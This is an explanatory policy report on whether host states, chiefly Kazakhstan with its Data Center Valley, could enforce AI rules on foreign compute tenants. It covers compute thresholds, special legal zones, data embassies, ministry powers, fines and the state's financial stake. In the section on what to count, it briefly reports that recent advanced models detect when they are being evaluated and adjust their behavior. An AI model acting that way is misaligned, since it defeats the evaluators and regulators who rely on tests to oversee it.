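The assumed speed matches Nvidia's rating for the Blackwell chips in its GB200 systems only if the tenant uses 8-bit numbers. Numbers stored with fewer binary digits are less precise but faster to multiply. With 16-bit numbers, long the usual format for training, the rating halves to 2.5 × 10^15 and each time doubles. Nvidia's headline figures are twice as high as these because they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which speeds up ordinary training very little.

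| Number format | Rated speed per chip | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 per second | 16 hours | 6.6 days |
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 per second | 32 hours | 13 days |

The cluster could therefore cross either threshold quickly, but the tenant may not need to cross one to train a frontier model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A host state that copied California's threshold would have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. The EU's threshold would probably catch them, but Anthropic has not published each total and has described many as considerably less than 10^26.

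*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more compute. For a host state, a threshold of 10^26 may still catch the largest runs, but a developer can stay under it and produce a model near the frontier.

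About 15,000 chips running for three months would reach 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. They would draw some 30 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the smallest building in the first phase at Ekibastuz. A law that applied only to sites above, say, 100 megawatts would not cover a site that size.

The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations at Ekibastuz and another 6 × 10^25 on the same model in Texas. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, but neither site reaches it alone. A copied threshold covers this run only if it counts all the computation that went into the model, wherever it took place. Kazakh officials would then need the developer's records from Texas, since the operator at Ekibastuz knows only about the computation done there.

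Developers are also discussing measures that do not depend on compute. Kaplan considers whether companies could agree not to cross a set level of pretraining loss without better safety methods. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it ignores the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be harder for a host state to use than a compute threshold, because only the developer can measure it, while the data center operator can at least see how many chips ran and for how long.

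### How a special legal zone can replace national rules

Even a well-drafted threshold has no effect where another rule overrides it. In 2026, Kazakhstan created a special regime for Alatau, a planned city about 47 kilometers north of Almaty, under a constitutional law, which ranks above ordinary statutes. Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces Special Legal Regime for Alatau City* (2026) explains that the city's regulatory acts prevail over conflicting national ones, including the tax code, though not over treaties Kazakhstan has ratified. The city's acts may also draw on the legal principles of England and Wales.

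Under the special legal regime, national AI law still applies in Alatau unless a city act conflicts with it. Suppose parliament required developers to notify the ministry before training above 10^25 operations. Developers in Alatau would have to notify too, but if a city act let licensed residents train without notice, those residents would be exempt. An evaluator therefore has to read the city's acts as they appear. According to The Astana Times' *Officials Detail Special Legal Regime for Alatau, Kazakhstan's Charter City*, the city may set up experimental legal regimes for AI, so a conflict is likely enough to be worth checking for.

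The government keeps control of these exceptions. A council under the prime minister approves Alatau's key regulations, and the Administration of Alatau licenses and supervises companies. The Administration, rather than the national ministry, would therefore be the natural body to inspect a data center there, though what its officials could demand to see would depend on its licensing terms.

The date of a license may matter as much as its terms. Morgan Lewis reports that licenses and approved activities in Alatau generally remain valid when legislation changes, and that adverse changes need a specific decision and usually a transition period. A developer licensed in Alatau in 2027 to train models could rely on this protection if Kazakhstan introduced a duty on developers in 2029. The duty would apply immediately to companies elsewhere in the country, but might apply to the Alatau developer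 later or not at all.

None of this applies in Ekibastuz, roughly 900 kilometers from Alatau. But Deputy Prime Minister Kanat Bozumbayev said in May that Kazakhstan would extend mechanisms that succeed in Alatau to other regions. If those included lighter rules for AI, the rules could apply to the data centers without an amendment to the AI law.

The AIFC, Astana's financial zone, works differently because companies can register there and do their business elsewhere. Chambers' *Kazakhstan* notes that it is also open to non-financial companies. A foreign developer could therefore set up an AIFC holding company to rent chips at Ekibastuz, and have the AIFC court decide a dispute over the lease.

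Registration changes the corporate and contract law that applies to the company more than it changes the company's AI duties. Under the AIFC's founding statute, national law still governs matters that the AIFC's own acts do not cover. The AIFC has its own data protection regulations, which complicates the treatment of personal data, but it has no separate version of the AI law's rules on banned capabilities or copyright. National officials would therefore still be responsible for inspecting the building and the training run inside it. An evaluator who sees "AIFC company" in a project announcement may wrongly assume that national law no longer applies to any of the data center.

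The UAE has two kinds of free zone. Federal law lets the financial free zones, the DIFC and the ADGM, replace federal civil and commercial law with their own, but federal criminal law still applies there. The many ordinary free zones, including port and industrial zones, have their own licensing authorities but remain under most federal law, so an operator in one is bound by most of the same federal rules as an operator on the mainland.

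A financial free zone's rules can apply outside the zone. The DIFC's data protection law covers companies incorporated in the zone wherever they process personal data. If a DIFC company trained a model on personal data at the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, the zone's regulator could demand the company's records, although it would probably need help from other authorities to enter the campus. A foreign tenant at the same campus with no DIFC company would not have to hand over its records under that law. Because the UAE has no comprehensive AI statute, the zones displace little national AI law for now.

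### Data embassies and who may enter them

A data embassy goes further than a special zone because another country's law governs what is inside. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first one with a 2017 agreement. Estonia keeps copies of critical government data on servers in Luxembourg so its digital services could continue after a cyberattack or other major crisis. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Sets June 2027 Launch for First Data Center Valley Facility* (2026) notes that the servers remain under Estonian state control.

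The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg protects Estonia's server rooms in Luxembourg much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter, and Estonia inspects its own equipment. Luxembourg has little to worry about because the tenant is a friendly government, the purpose is backup, and EU law binds both countries. The same arrangement for a commercial AI cluster would give a foreign country, or a company under its law, a place where the host state could not check what the chips were doing.

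Saudi Arabia has proposed something close to that in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) points out that the term "AI" appears only in the draft law's title, while its text refers to "advanced technologies". A hub can be a whole data center or a clearly separated part of one, so foreign law could apply in one hall and Saudi law in the next.

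The draft has three types of hub. The table lists the terms that CMS and the law firm Reed Smith describe, and the inspectors those terms imply.

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use only | That government's | That government; Saudi officials only if the agreement between the two states allows it |
| Extended | A private operator with an agreement with the Saudi authority | The law of a foreign government that also has an agreement with Saudi Arabia | The foreign government's regulators; Saudi officials as far as the agreements allow |
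| Virtual | A Saudi-registered service provider that the Saudi authority has approved | The law of the foreign state where the customers are domiciled | The Saudi authority, if it sees a threat to national interests; foreign courts, by ordering access to customer data |

A foreign AI developer could not use a private hub for its own business. A virtual hub would suit it best, since it could rent from an approved Saudi company without waiting for two governments to negotiate. DGA Group reports in *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) that only private and extended hubs need bilateral agreements. Virtual hubs would also leave Saudi authorities the most power to intervene.

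It is debatable how far foreign law would displace a Saudi AI rule in a virtual hub. The draft gives foreign courts power over customer data stored in Saudi Arabia. A developer could say that its training text and model weights are customer data, so its home country's law governs the whole training run. A Saudi regulator could answer that its rule governs training, which happens on Saudi soil, and leaves the data under foreign law. The final text would need to address this, or the two sides would first discover their disagreement during an inspection.

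Even when a data center is under foreign jurisdiction, there may be no foreign AI rule that applies to it. If a developer from the United States used a hub in Saudi Arabia under American law, no general federal AI statute would govern what it ran there, and state laws would apply only as far as their terms covered the company's activity abroad. Saudi Arabia would have given up its authority, and another regulator might not take it over.

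As a last resort, Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could terminate the agreements to protect national security or because diplomatic relations had ended. Reed Smith reports that a hub's privileges would then continue for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type. That is enough time to close a government archive in good order, but in 120 days the 100,000-chip cluster in the Ekibastuz example could also perform 10^26 operations nine times, even at the slower 16-bit speed, and copy the results abroad.

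There was no sign by December 2026 that the draft hub law had been enacted. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as unenacted and says the draft never proposed a framework for regulating AI. DGA Group's July survey of Saudi policy, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), lists a Responsible AI Policy, a national risk management framework and several other measures from that year, but not the hub law.

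Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts and industry insiders had expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain American chips under planned export restrictions, since foreign parties would control the computers. Soon after the draft was published, the United States dropped those restrictions, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips to a Saudi state-owned buyer. This may have removed part of the reason for the draft and may help explain why it has stalled. An evaluator should treat Saudi data centers as under ordinary Saudi law until a hub law appears in the official gazette. The law would take effect 60 days after that.

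Kazakhstan's plan is at an earlier stage. The Prime Minister's announcement, *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region*, mentions a "Cloud First Policy (Data Embassy)" project, under which foreign states could keep data in Kazakhstan with "full legal sovereignty" over it. The Times of Central Asia reports that the government has not said whether such data would go to Ekibastuz. The announcement does not include inspection terms. Full sovereignty would ordinarily mean only the foreign state could inspect its own servers, as in Luxembourg.

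The plan concerns the data of foreign states, so as it stands it would not help the private developer in the Ekibastuz case. It might help a foreign ministry or a state-owned AI laboratory. If one of these trained a model on servers with embassy status, Kazakh officials would have no clear right to enter, and they might be unable to check compliance even with the copyright rule, the firmest rule that applies to the private developer.

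## Check who enforces the rule, with what resources and what record

Even when a copied rule applies to a company in a data center, an official has to enforce it. Kazakhstan gave that job to a ministry that is just over a year old. Evidence about the ministry's powers, staff and decisions is spread across three statutes, several official websites and local lawyers' writing, so it helps to know beforehand what to collect.

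### What to count

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An overseer must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost also looks for an independent forum and "demonstrated enforcement", so a regulator with wide powers but no cases would not get his top mark.

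Of the arrangements Rost rates, the US Food and Drug Administration scores highest on accountability. It reviews AI-based medical devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of harmful incidents. It can also order a recall or withdraw a device's authorization. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 such devices. Rost assigned the ratings alone and warns that another analyst might rate borderline cases differently, but his questions are useful even to readers who disagree with his ratings.

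The table turns them into items that an evaluator can look up in a host state.

| Item | Evidence to look for | Poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | A statute or decree that gives one body the job | A strategy that promises a new body |
| Inspection powers | Written powers to enter sites, demand logs and order tests | A general reference to "supervision" |
| Technical staff | The number of people who can read training records or test a model | The ministry's total headcount |
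| Budget | Money received for enforcement this year | Cost estimates and pledges |
| Independence | Past action against state bodies or state-owned companies | The word "independent" in a statute |
| Penalties | Fines or orders that cost a company more than complying would | A long list of offenses |
| Published decisions | Cases with the facts, the outcome and the company's name | Announcements of future checks |

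The technical skill that enforcement staff need depends on the rule. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its vendor keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the vendor had to disclose it. A regulator of similar software, which would include most loan-scoring programs, mainly needs a few statisticians and the power to demand documents.

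The most advanced models are harder to check. Rost notes that recent ones detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, and that full access to a model's internal numbers and training logs doesn't solve the problem. To check a foreign tenant's model for dangerous abilities, a ministry would need specialists whom the leading laboratories are also trying to hire.

### Staff and money in the EU and in poorer countries

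The EU wrote the rules that others copied, so its own staffing is a useful benchmark. In April 2026, Chowdhury and Das reported that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had around 140 staff. They also reported that only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated national enforcement bodies, although the deadline had been August 2025. Both numbers will go out of date, so an evaluator should look for newer ones. The AI Office's workload has grown since then, because the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

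The EU's AI Office has 140 staff, or one for every 3.2 million of the EU's 450 million residents. At the same ratio, Kazakhstan, with about 20 million residents, would have an office of six. That would be far too small, because reading one developer's training records takes as many hours in a small country as in a large one. The staff count is also an imperfect measure of EU enforcement, since the AI Office makes policy and supports research too, and national authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems.

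Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index 2025, which tracks the capacity of 40 countries to govern AI. In the index, middle-income countries trail high-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in their ability to implement regulation. Chowdhury and Das call this gap structural rather than a matter of political will. It is a reason to expect weaker enforcement in Kazakhstan, an upper-middle-income country, than in the Gulf states, but an average can't settle any one case. The UAE's unfinished privacy regulations show that a rich state can also leave a law without the means to enforce it.

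An evaluator should check how much money has been raised as well as how much is planned, as Rwanda's case shows. Its government approved a national AI policy in April 2023 and estimated that it would cost $76.5 million over five years. As of 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since the estimate covers the whole policy and 2023 was its first year. But the Responsible AI Office that the policy promised had still not opened three years later.

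Ghana's strategy announced a Responsible AI Office in 2023, and Indonesia's called for an AI ethics council in 2020, but neither body existed in April 2026. In Bangladesh, Chowdhury and Das expect a proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another part of government, most with no background in machine learning.

### Kazakhstan's ministry and its powers

Kazakhstan began with more administrative capacity than these countries did. President Tokayev created the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in September 2025 by reorganizing an existing digital ministry, and told the government to redistribute the staff, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Creates Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development*. The new ministry therefore inherited officials with long experience in digital administration. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's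 AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability* (2026) cites a ranking that puts Kazakhstan tenth in the world for online government services.

AI specialists are harder to find. The same article reports that the country spends less than 1 percent of its economic output on research and development, nearly all of it public money. In October 2025, when the AI bill passed by the Mazhilis, then the lower house, came before the Senate, Senator Suindik Aldashev also described an acute shortage of engineers, programmers and data analysts.

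Amangeldy (2026), in *AI Regulation And The Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence In Kazakhstan*, writes that the ministry drafts and enforces AI legislation, manages digital infrastructure that includes data centers and the National AI Platform, and runs training programs. The paper doesn't give the number of inspectors or the enforcement budget, so an evaluator would have to ask the ministry for both.

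The enforcer's independence is doubtful. According to a government page that predates the reorganization, the Digital Assets and Breakthrough Technologies Committee was responsible for both the "development and regulation" of AI. If the National AI Platform broke the AI law, the ministry would have to investigate a system it manages.

Kazakhstan's AI law gives the ministry "control and supervisory functions" in a single phrase of Article 13. None of its 31 articles lets an official enter a data center, demand a tenant's logs or order a test of a model. A companion law, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), adds inspections, but they concern permits for information security work and surveillance equipment. The companion law refers to the Business Code for how to conduct unscheduled inspections, so that code is the next place to look for a power that could cover AI.

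The ministry's Information Security Committee may come closest to having inspectors with a reason to visit a large data center. It lists state control of information security and the coordination of "critically important facilities" among its tasks. Its officials would look at whether intruders could get into the network, and a tenant could satisfy them without describing the model it was training.

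The ministry has firmer control over the state's own AI. Vice-Minister Dmitry Mun told the Senate that it examines the technical specification, purpose and budget of any information system that a state body wants to build, and checks that a person makes the final decision. It does this before anyone uses the system, without having to wait for a complaint. To judge how carefully the ministry's specialists work, an evaluator could ask how many projects they have reviewed and how many they have sent back or refused. The review doesn't cover a private tenant's training run.

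Residents can also start a case themselves. The companion law bans fully automated decisions that change a person's rights unless the person consents or another law allows them. It also lets people object to automated processing of their data. The company must consider an objection within three working days and report the result, which the person can appeal. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software could use this route even if the ministry had no inspectors.

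### The fines in Kazakhstan's law

The penalties are in a third law, which amends the Code of Administrative Offences. The Mazhilis first passed it in September 2025, and the president signed it together with the AI law. Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two main parts of the new Article 641-1. One punishes owners who do not tell users that content is AI-made when it may mislead them. The other, according to a summary by the accounting firm EY, punishes owners who fail to manage the risks of a high-risk system, if harm results. That harm can be damage to health or well-being, discrimination, human rights violations or prohibited information. Harm serious enough to be a crime falls under criminal law instead.

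The code sets fines in monthly calculation indices, a unit the government revalues each year. One index is worth 4,325 tenge in 2026. The table gives the fines in tenge, with EY's conversion into dollars.

| Offender | First offense | Repeat within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 64,875 tenge ($127.50) | 129,750 tenge ($255) |
| Small business or nonprofit | 86,500 tenge ($170) | 216,250 tenge ($425) |
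| Medium-sized business | 129,750 tenge ($255) | 302,750 tenge ($595) |
| Large business | 432,500 tenge ($850) | 865,000 tenge ($1,700) |

The tenge has since strengthened. The largest fine is worth about $1,890 at the exchange rate shown on The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation* page in late November 2026.

Kazakhstan punishes some clerical failures at least as heavily as AI offenses. In January 2026 it amended the same code to fine large employers who do not enter job contracts in a state register on time. They pay 150 indices for a first offense, compared with 100 for a large company's first AI offense, and 200 for a repeat, the same as for AI.

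The requirement that harm must result matters more than the size of the fine. A hospital group that runs high-risk diagnostic software without ever assessing its risks breaks Article 18 of the AI law from the first day. Under the second offense, however, officials can fine it only after a patient is harmed, even if an inspector finds the missing assessment earlier. The EU Act allows fines for breaching the equivalent duty whether or not anyone has been harmed.

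Owners also classify their own systems, and the second offense covers only high-risk ones. A company that wrongly labels its software medium-risk would have a defense, at least until the ministry or a court rejected the label. Article 641-1 sets no specific fine for several other duties in the AI law, such as keeping documentation and supporting users. Someone could still claim damages, or the data protection law might apply if the software used personal data.

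### Whether the fines could change a company's behavior

The largest Kazakh fine, $1,700, is tiny compared with the business it might apply to. One projection is that a single Kazakh data center campus will export $3.1 billion a year. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for many breaches of the AI Act. On $3.1 billion, that would be $93 million, nearly 55,000 times the Kazakh maximum.

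The comparison is rough because the campus and the offender are probably different parties. The campus's exports would be mainly rent from foreign tenants, while Article 641-1 applies to the owner or holder of an AI system, which could be one tenant among several. An EU-style fine should therefore be based on the tenant's own turnover. For a tenant with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, 3 percent is $300 million. That is also a maximum, which regulators seldom impose. Even with these corrections, $1,700 is not a serious sum for a company that can rent a large cluster.

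A better calculation compares the fine with the cost of obeying. A company that cares only about money will comply if

cost of complying < chance of a fine × size of the fine.

Suppose a proper yearly risk assessment costs $50,000. With a fine of $1,700, ignoring the rule is cheaper even if the ministry catches every offender. If it catches one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500,000 for compliance to be cheaper. With a possible fine of $300 million, compliance would be cheaper if the chance of being caught were above 1 in 6,000. A small regulator that can rarely inspect anyone therefore needs large fines more than a big one does.

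Fines could be much larger if officials treated each unlabeled video as a separate offense. A company that published 10,000 of them could then owe about $17 million. Kazakh courts would have to decide whether the code allows this, but the risk-management offense, which is closer to the dangers of advanced AI, is harder to count as many separate offenses.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov agree that the fines are "not significant" for medium-sized and large businesses, but expect closer attention from regulators, the public and the media to hurt them more. This is plausible for the banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms they have in mind, which have Kazakh customers to lose. A foreign tenant with no local customers has less to fear from bad press in Kazakhstan, although a story about unsafe work in its data center could spread abroad.

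### Sanctions stronger than a fine

An order to stop would cost the tenant far more than a fine. If Kazakhstan's ministry could suspend the 100,000-chip cluster from the Ekibastuz example for a week, the tenant would lose $33.6 million in rent on idle chips, at $2 per chip per hour. That equals nearly 20,000 of the largest fines, not counting the delay to the model. Vietnam's law lets its ministry suspend a system, but Kazakhstan's AI law gives its ministry no such power.

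Under Article 18 of the Kazakh law, an owner that finds a risk of one of the banned practices must act immediately to prevent and minimize damage, if necessary by suspending the system or shutting it down. The Senate strengthened this article, since the Mazhilis version required owners only to minimize damage. But the duty depends on an owner deciding that its own system is dangerous, and a tenant under pressure to finish a model has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't.

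Blocking a service is only a partial substitute for other enforcement. If Kazakh authorities blocked a foreign chatbot that ignored the labeling rules, its provider would lose its users in the country. But blocking would not work against a tenant that trains models at Ekibastuz and sells elsewhere. An effective order against that tenant would tell the data center operator to switch off the chips, so an evaluator should check whether the law, the operator's permits or the lease allows such an order.

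Lawmakers knew the penalties were incomplete. Mun told senators that the ministry would propose further changes to the administrative and criminal codes to settle who is liable when AI causes an incident. Mazhilis deputy Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva said her working group had been unable, for technical reasons, to include criminal liability in the AI package. She had proposed in another bill that using AI should count as an aggravating circumstance in fraud. The assessment should include any such amendments made since then, because they could give the state more power over AI companies without changing the AI law.

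Insurance might add some private pressure. The Senate changed the law to allow compulsory as well as voluntary liability insurance for AI, and Mun said the ministry was working on a compulsory scheme for high-risk systems. An insurer that had to pay for the damage would want to examine a system before covering it, and might hire the specialists the ministry lacks. The AI law leaves the details of the insurance to other laws.

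### Audits, sector rules and cases so far

An enforcement record includes more than fines and court cases. The audits and lists of trusted high-risk systems under Kazakhstan's AI law also count, and an evaluator can look for the lists on ministry websites. Amangeldy describes the lists as a form of monitoring, but the stated purpose of Article 19 is to build trust and spread good practice, and a company with something to hide would not apply to be listed.

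The audits themselves are more demanding, since Article 20 requires an auditor to assess the quality and legality of the training data and look for banned capabilities. EY notes that private auditors do this work under rules that a ministry approved in 2018 for ordinary information systems, so an evaluator should check whether any of them can examine a machine learning model. The evaluator should also ask how many applications the auditors have rejected, because if every system passes, the list may be little more than advertising.

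Specialized regulators may end up doing more than the AI ministry. The Times of Central Asia reports that a bill with safety requirements for AI in medicine passed its first reading on 25 November 2026 in the Kurultai, Kazakhstan's new parliament. The bill needs two more readings. The health ministry drafted rules in May that would require AI tools to undergo clinical testing, enter a register once approved, and be monitored for safety while in use.

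These rules would cover a growing practice. More than 700 Kazakh healthcare facilities use AI, and one program, Cerebra, has analyzed brain scans from over 23,500 patients with suspected strokes since September 2025. A register with test results would let outsiders see what a regulator had checked, which is not possible under the general AI law for most systems. It would also fit the health ministry's existing work. A hospital can't easily hide the software its doctors use, and injured patients are likely to complain.

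Kazakhstan's financial regulator has chosen not to add rules for AI. Its chair, Madina Abylkasymova, considers the current rules on cybersecurity, data protection and risk management sufficient and does not intend to restrict AI until uniform global standards exist. About three quarters of the country's banks already use AI, including for lending decisions, and some in the industry privately fear that supervisors will fall behind as models become more complex. A bank supervisor can punish reckless lending whether a clerk or a program approved the loans, so a lack of AI cases in finance wouldn't mean that banks' use of AI was unsupervised.

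Some new "rules" are statements of intent. In October 2026 the newspaper Vremya ran a headline saying that Kazakhstan had approved rules for AI at work. Slegina (2026) explains in the article that representatives of state bodies, employers and unions had signed a declaration on ethical use, human decisions and retraining. A declaration may influence later law, but an inspector can't fine anyone for breaching it.

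Lawyers' accounts of the AI law's first months discuss fines that companies might face but none that companies have paid. In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov wrote that the courts' practice on personal data, unlike their practice on AI, is well developed and that companies are often held liable. Khamidullina had found very few data judgments in early 2024, so either the courts have become busier or the later description includes cases that her earlier review did not count. If the newer description is right, AI claims that also involve personal data have a better chance than claims under the AI law alone.

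The Gulf's voluntary AI documents create no offenses, so any cases would come mainly under data protection law. In Saudi Arabia, a useful check is whether any of the 48 privacy decisions concerned an AI system. In Dubai's financial zone, it is whether any decision has applied the zone's regulation on autonomous systems. The UAE's federal authority for AI and data is so new that its first budget and appointments will be more informative for now than a case count.

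### What an empty record can mean

A regulator may have published no cases because companies are complying, because companies or victims don't know the rule exists, or because the regulator knows of breaches and does nothing. Each of these situations leaves other evidence that can help identify it.

Inspections that find nothing wrong are evidence of compliance. If inspectors choose 50 companies at random, check them properly and find no breach, the share of offenders is probably below 6 percent, because a higher rate would usually have produced at least one case. The random choice matters because companies that volunteer for a check are likely to be more careful.

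An evaluator can test some rules without the regulator's help. Labels on AI-made content, for example, are supposed to be visible. If a researcher collects 200 advertisements that Kazakh companies admit to having made with AI, and 150 have no warning, then compliance can't explain the lack of fines. This method won't work for risk assessments, which companies keep in their own files.

A reasonable guess is that smaller Kazakh companies do not know the AI law applies to them. *AI without rules is a time bomb*, a post on the site of the technology park Astana Hub, claims this is true of most companies, but the claim is an impression rather than a survey finding. Pitolin (2026), writing in Forbes Kazakhstan, cites figures from the national chamber of entrepreneurs that almost 70 percent of Kazakh companies have difficulty meeting regulatory requirements, but those figures cover every kind of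 rule and concern difficulty more than ignorance. A short survey could ask companies whether they have classified their AI systems and where they keep the result. A large foreign AI developer with lawyers in several countries could hardly claim not to know the law.

Victims may also not realize that a video is fake, in which case they won't complain and the labeling offense stays out of the statistics. Smyshlyaeva told senators that many deepfakes are now so good that existing systems struggle to find them automatically unless a person complains. She added that most countries punish what people do with a deepfake, such as fraud, more than the making of it. Kazakh police may therefore already be handling AI cases under the fraud article of the criminal code, and a search limited to Article 641-1 would miss them.

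The easiest way to recognize inaction is to compare complaints with cases. If the ministry has received 80 complaints about unlabeled content and opened no case, the problem is either within the ministry or in how the offense is worded. Asking what happened to a few of the complaints should show which. An official may have had no time, been unable to prove harm, or been told to leave a particular company alone. If the ministry has received no complaints, ignorance is a more likely explanation, though residents may also have given up on complaining. A regulator's refusal to release the number of complaints is some reason to suspect inaction.

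The lack of inspections of foreign tenants at Ekibastuz has another explanation. Data Center Valley has not opened, so in December 2026 it has no tenants to inspect. Before the first one arrives, it is worth recording, with dates, whether the ministry hires anyone who can read a training log, whether it writes an inspection procedure that covers data centers, and whether parliament makes skipping a risk assessment an offense even when no one has been hurt.

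## Weigh the state's own stake in the data centers

The ministry that would inspect foreign tenants at Ekibastuz also has orders to get the campus built. The Astana Times reports that on 6 November 2026 Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov told the AI ministry and the telecommunications company Kazakhtelecom to finish the data centers and open them on schedule. An official who held up a tenant over a missing safety document would make the minister's task harder.

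A host state's conflict of interest usually develops in four steps. Its government first courts foreign companies with land and low taxes. A state-owned company then invests in the project, so the state earns more when the data centers are full. The state also supplies the electricity or sets its price, and it may build power stations that need a large customer. Finally, a ministry has to enforce AI rules against the companies that the rest of the government brought in. If a penalty drove a tenant away, the state would lose export income, dividends and a buyer for its power.

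### Who owns and runs Data Center Valley

Kazakhstan has taken the first three steps at Ekibastuz and will face the fourth when the campus opens. Zhdanov reports in *Transtelecom To Spend Nearly 400 Billion Tenge On Data Center In Ekibastuz* that Kazakhtelecom owned all of KT-Telecom, the campus operator, on 1 April 2026. The national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns most of Kazakhtelecom. The fund's only shareholder is a Finance Ministry committee, according to the stock exchange's *Information on shares and shareholders of "SWF Samruk-Kazyna"* (KASE, 2026).

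Two correct figures are in use for the fund's holding in Kazakhtelecom. Samruk-Kazyna (2026) announced in April that it had raised its share of the outstanding ordinary shares from 80.85 to 91.28 percent. The exchange's *Information on shares and shareholders of "Kazakhtelecom" as of July 1, 2026* (KASE, 2026) lists 80.52 percent because it also counts preferred shares and shares that the company has bought back. Ordinary shares normally carry the votes, so 91 percent is the better measure of control.

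The fund said it made the purchase partly because of Kazakhtelecom's plans for AI infrastructure. It intends to offer shares to the public by 2029, which would shrink the state's stake. Until then, the fund has a reason to want a high share price, and trouble with a major tenant could lower it.

The state also has smaller interests in the project. The national railway owns 25 percent of Transtelecom, which plans to spend nearly 400 billion tenge (about $870 million) on its own data center at the campus and will buy construction services from KT-Telecom. Samruk-Kazyna owns 85 percent of the grid operator, according to KASE's *Information on shares and shareholders of "KEGOC" as of January 1, 2026* (2026), and the OECD lists the power generator Samruk Energy as one of the fund's subsidiaries.

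The AI ministry negotiates and signs deals for the campus. It has an agreement with the American company Firebird, described below, and a memorandum with Kazakhtelecom and the AI infrastructure company Aleria, announced in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Trilateral Memorandum of Understanding Signed to Advance Data Center Valley Project*. Zhaslan Madiyev, now the AI minister, signed an earlier investment agreement for two other data centers when he was digital minister. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan to Build Largest Hyperscale Data Centers* puts that project, with the Singaporean company GK Hyperscale, at $1.5 billion and 200 megawatts.

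State ownership could also help a regulator. KT-Telecom will know which companies rent space and how much power they draw. The government, which controls KT-Telecom through the fund, could tell it to report this information every month without waiting for a new statute. There is no public sign that the government has done so. An evaluator could ask whether the ministry receives any data from KT-Telecom, and whether the officials who receive it are also responsible for attracting investors.

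### The Firebird deal and the terms on offer

The largest deal so far is with Firebird, an Nvidia-backed builder of AI data centers, and consists of agreements signed in June 2026 worth up to $10 billion. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley* lists two documents: a cooperation agreement between the AI ministry and Firebird, and a binding term sheet between Kazakhtelecom and Firebird. The plan is for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that would earn at least $3 billion a year from exports.

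Much of the money is not yet committed. Stan (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* that the first phase is about $5 billion, including $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom, and that most of the total is still only a memorandum. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, calls the project a joint venture and says Firebird already has service agreements with major global companies. He did not name these companies, but they matter to an evaluator because they, rather than Firebird, may decide what the chips compute.

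The first phase has three data centers with a combined capacity of 304 megawatts, all due to open in 2027. A 68-megawatt center should open in the second quarter, Firebird's 164-megawatt center in the third, and a 72-megawatt center in the fourth. The government wants to reach 1 gigawatt by 2029. For comparison, Kazakhstan keeps all its government data in one 6-megawatt data center, as Bektenov told parliament in June (Interfax's *Kazakhstan to launch first Data Center Valley facility in H1 2027* (2026)).

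The sizes and dates are best read as targets. In that June speech Bektenov promised 125 megawatts in the first half of 2027 and another 125 in 2028. By September the first facility's planned capacity was 50 megawatts, according to *Kazakhstan Seeks Digital Leverage in AI Race* (Satubaldina, 2026). In November the planned capacity was 68 megawatts, and builders were still laying the foundations.

KT-Telecom's *AI HUB / Data Center Valley*, the operator's offer to investors, lists zero rates of corporate income tax, property tax and land tax. It also promises electricity at about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, legal protection and "stability of regulatory conditions". A company can join in three ways:

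- **Renting space.** KT-Telecom provides the building, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own chips. Contracts run for 10 to 20 years on "take-or-pay" terms, so the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it.
- **Building its own data center.** KT-Telecom provides land and connections, and the customer designs, builds and runs a site of up to 300 megawatts.
- **Ordering a building.** KT-Telecom builds to the customer's design and leases out the result.

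The choice affects what the state can find out. A foreign company that builds its own data center is both operator and tenant, so KT-Telecom would know little beyond how much power the site uses.

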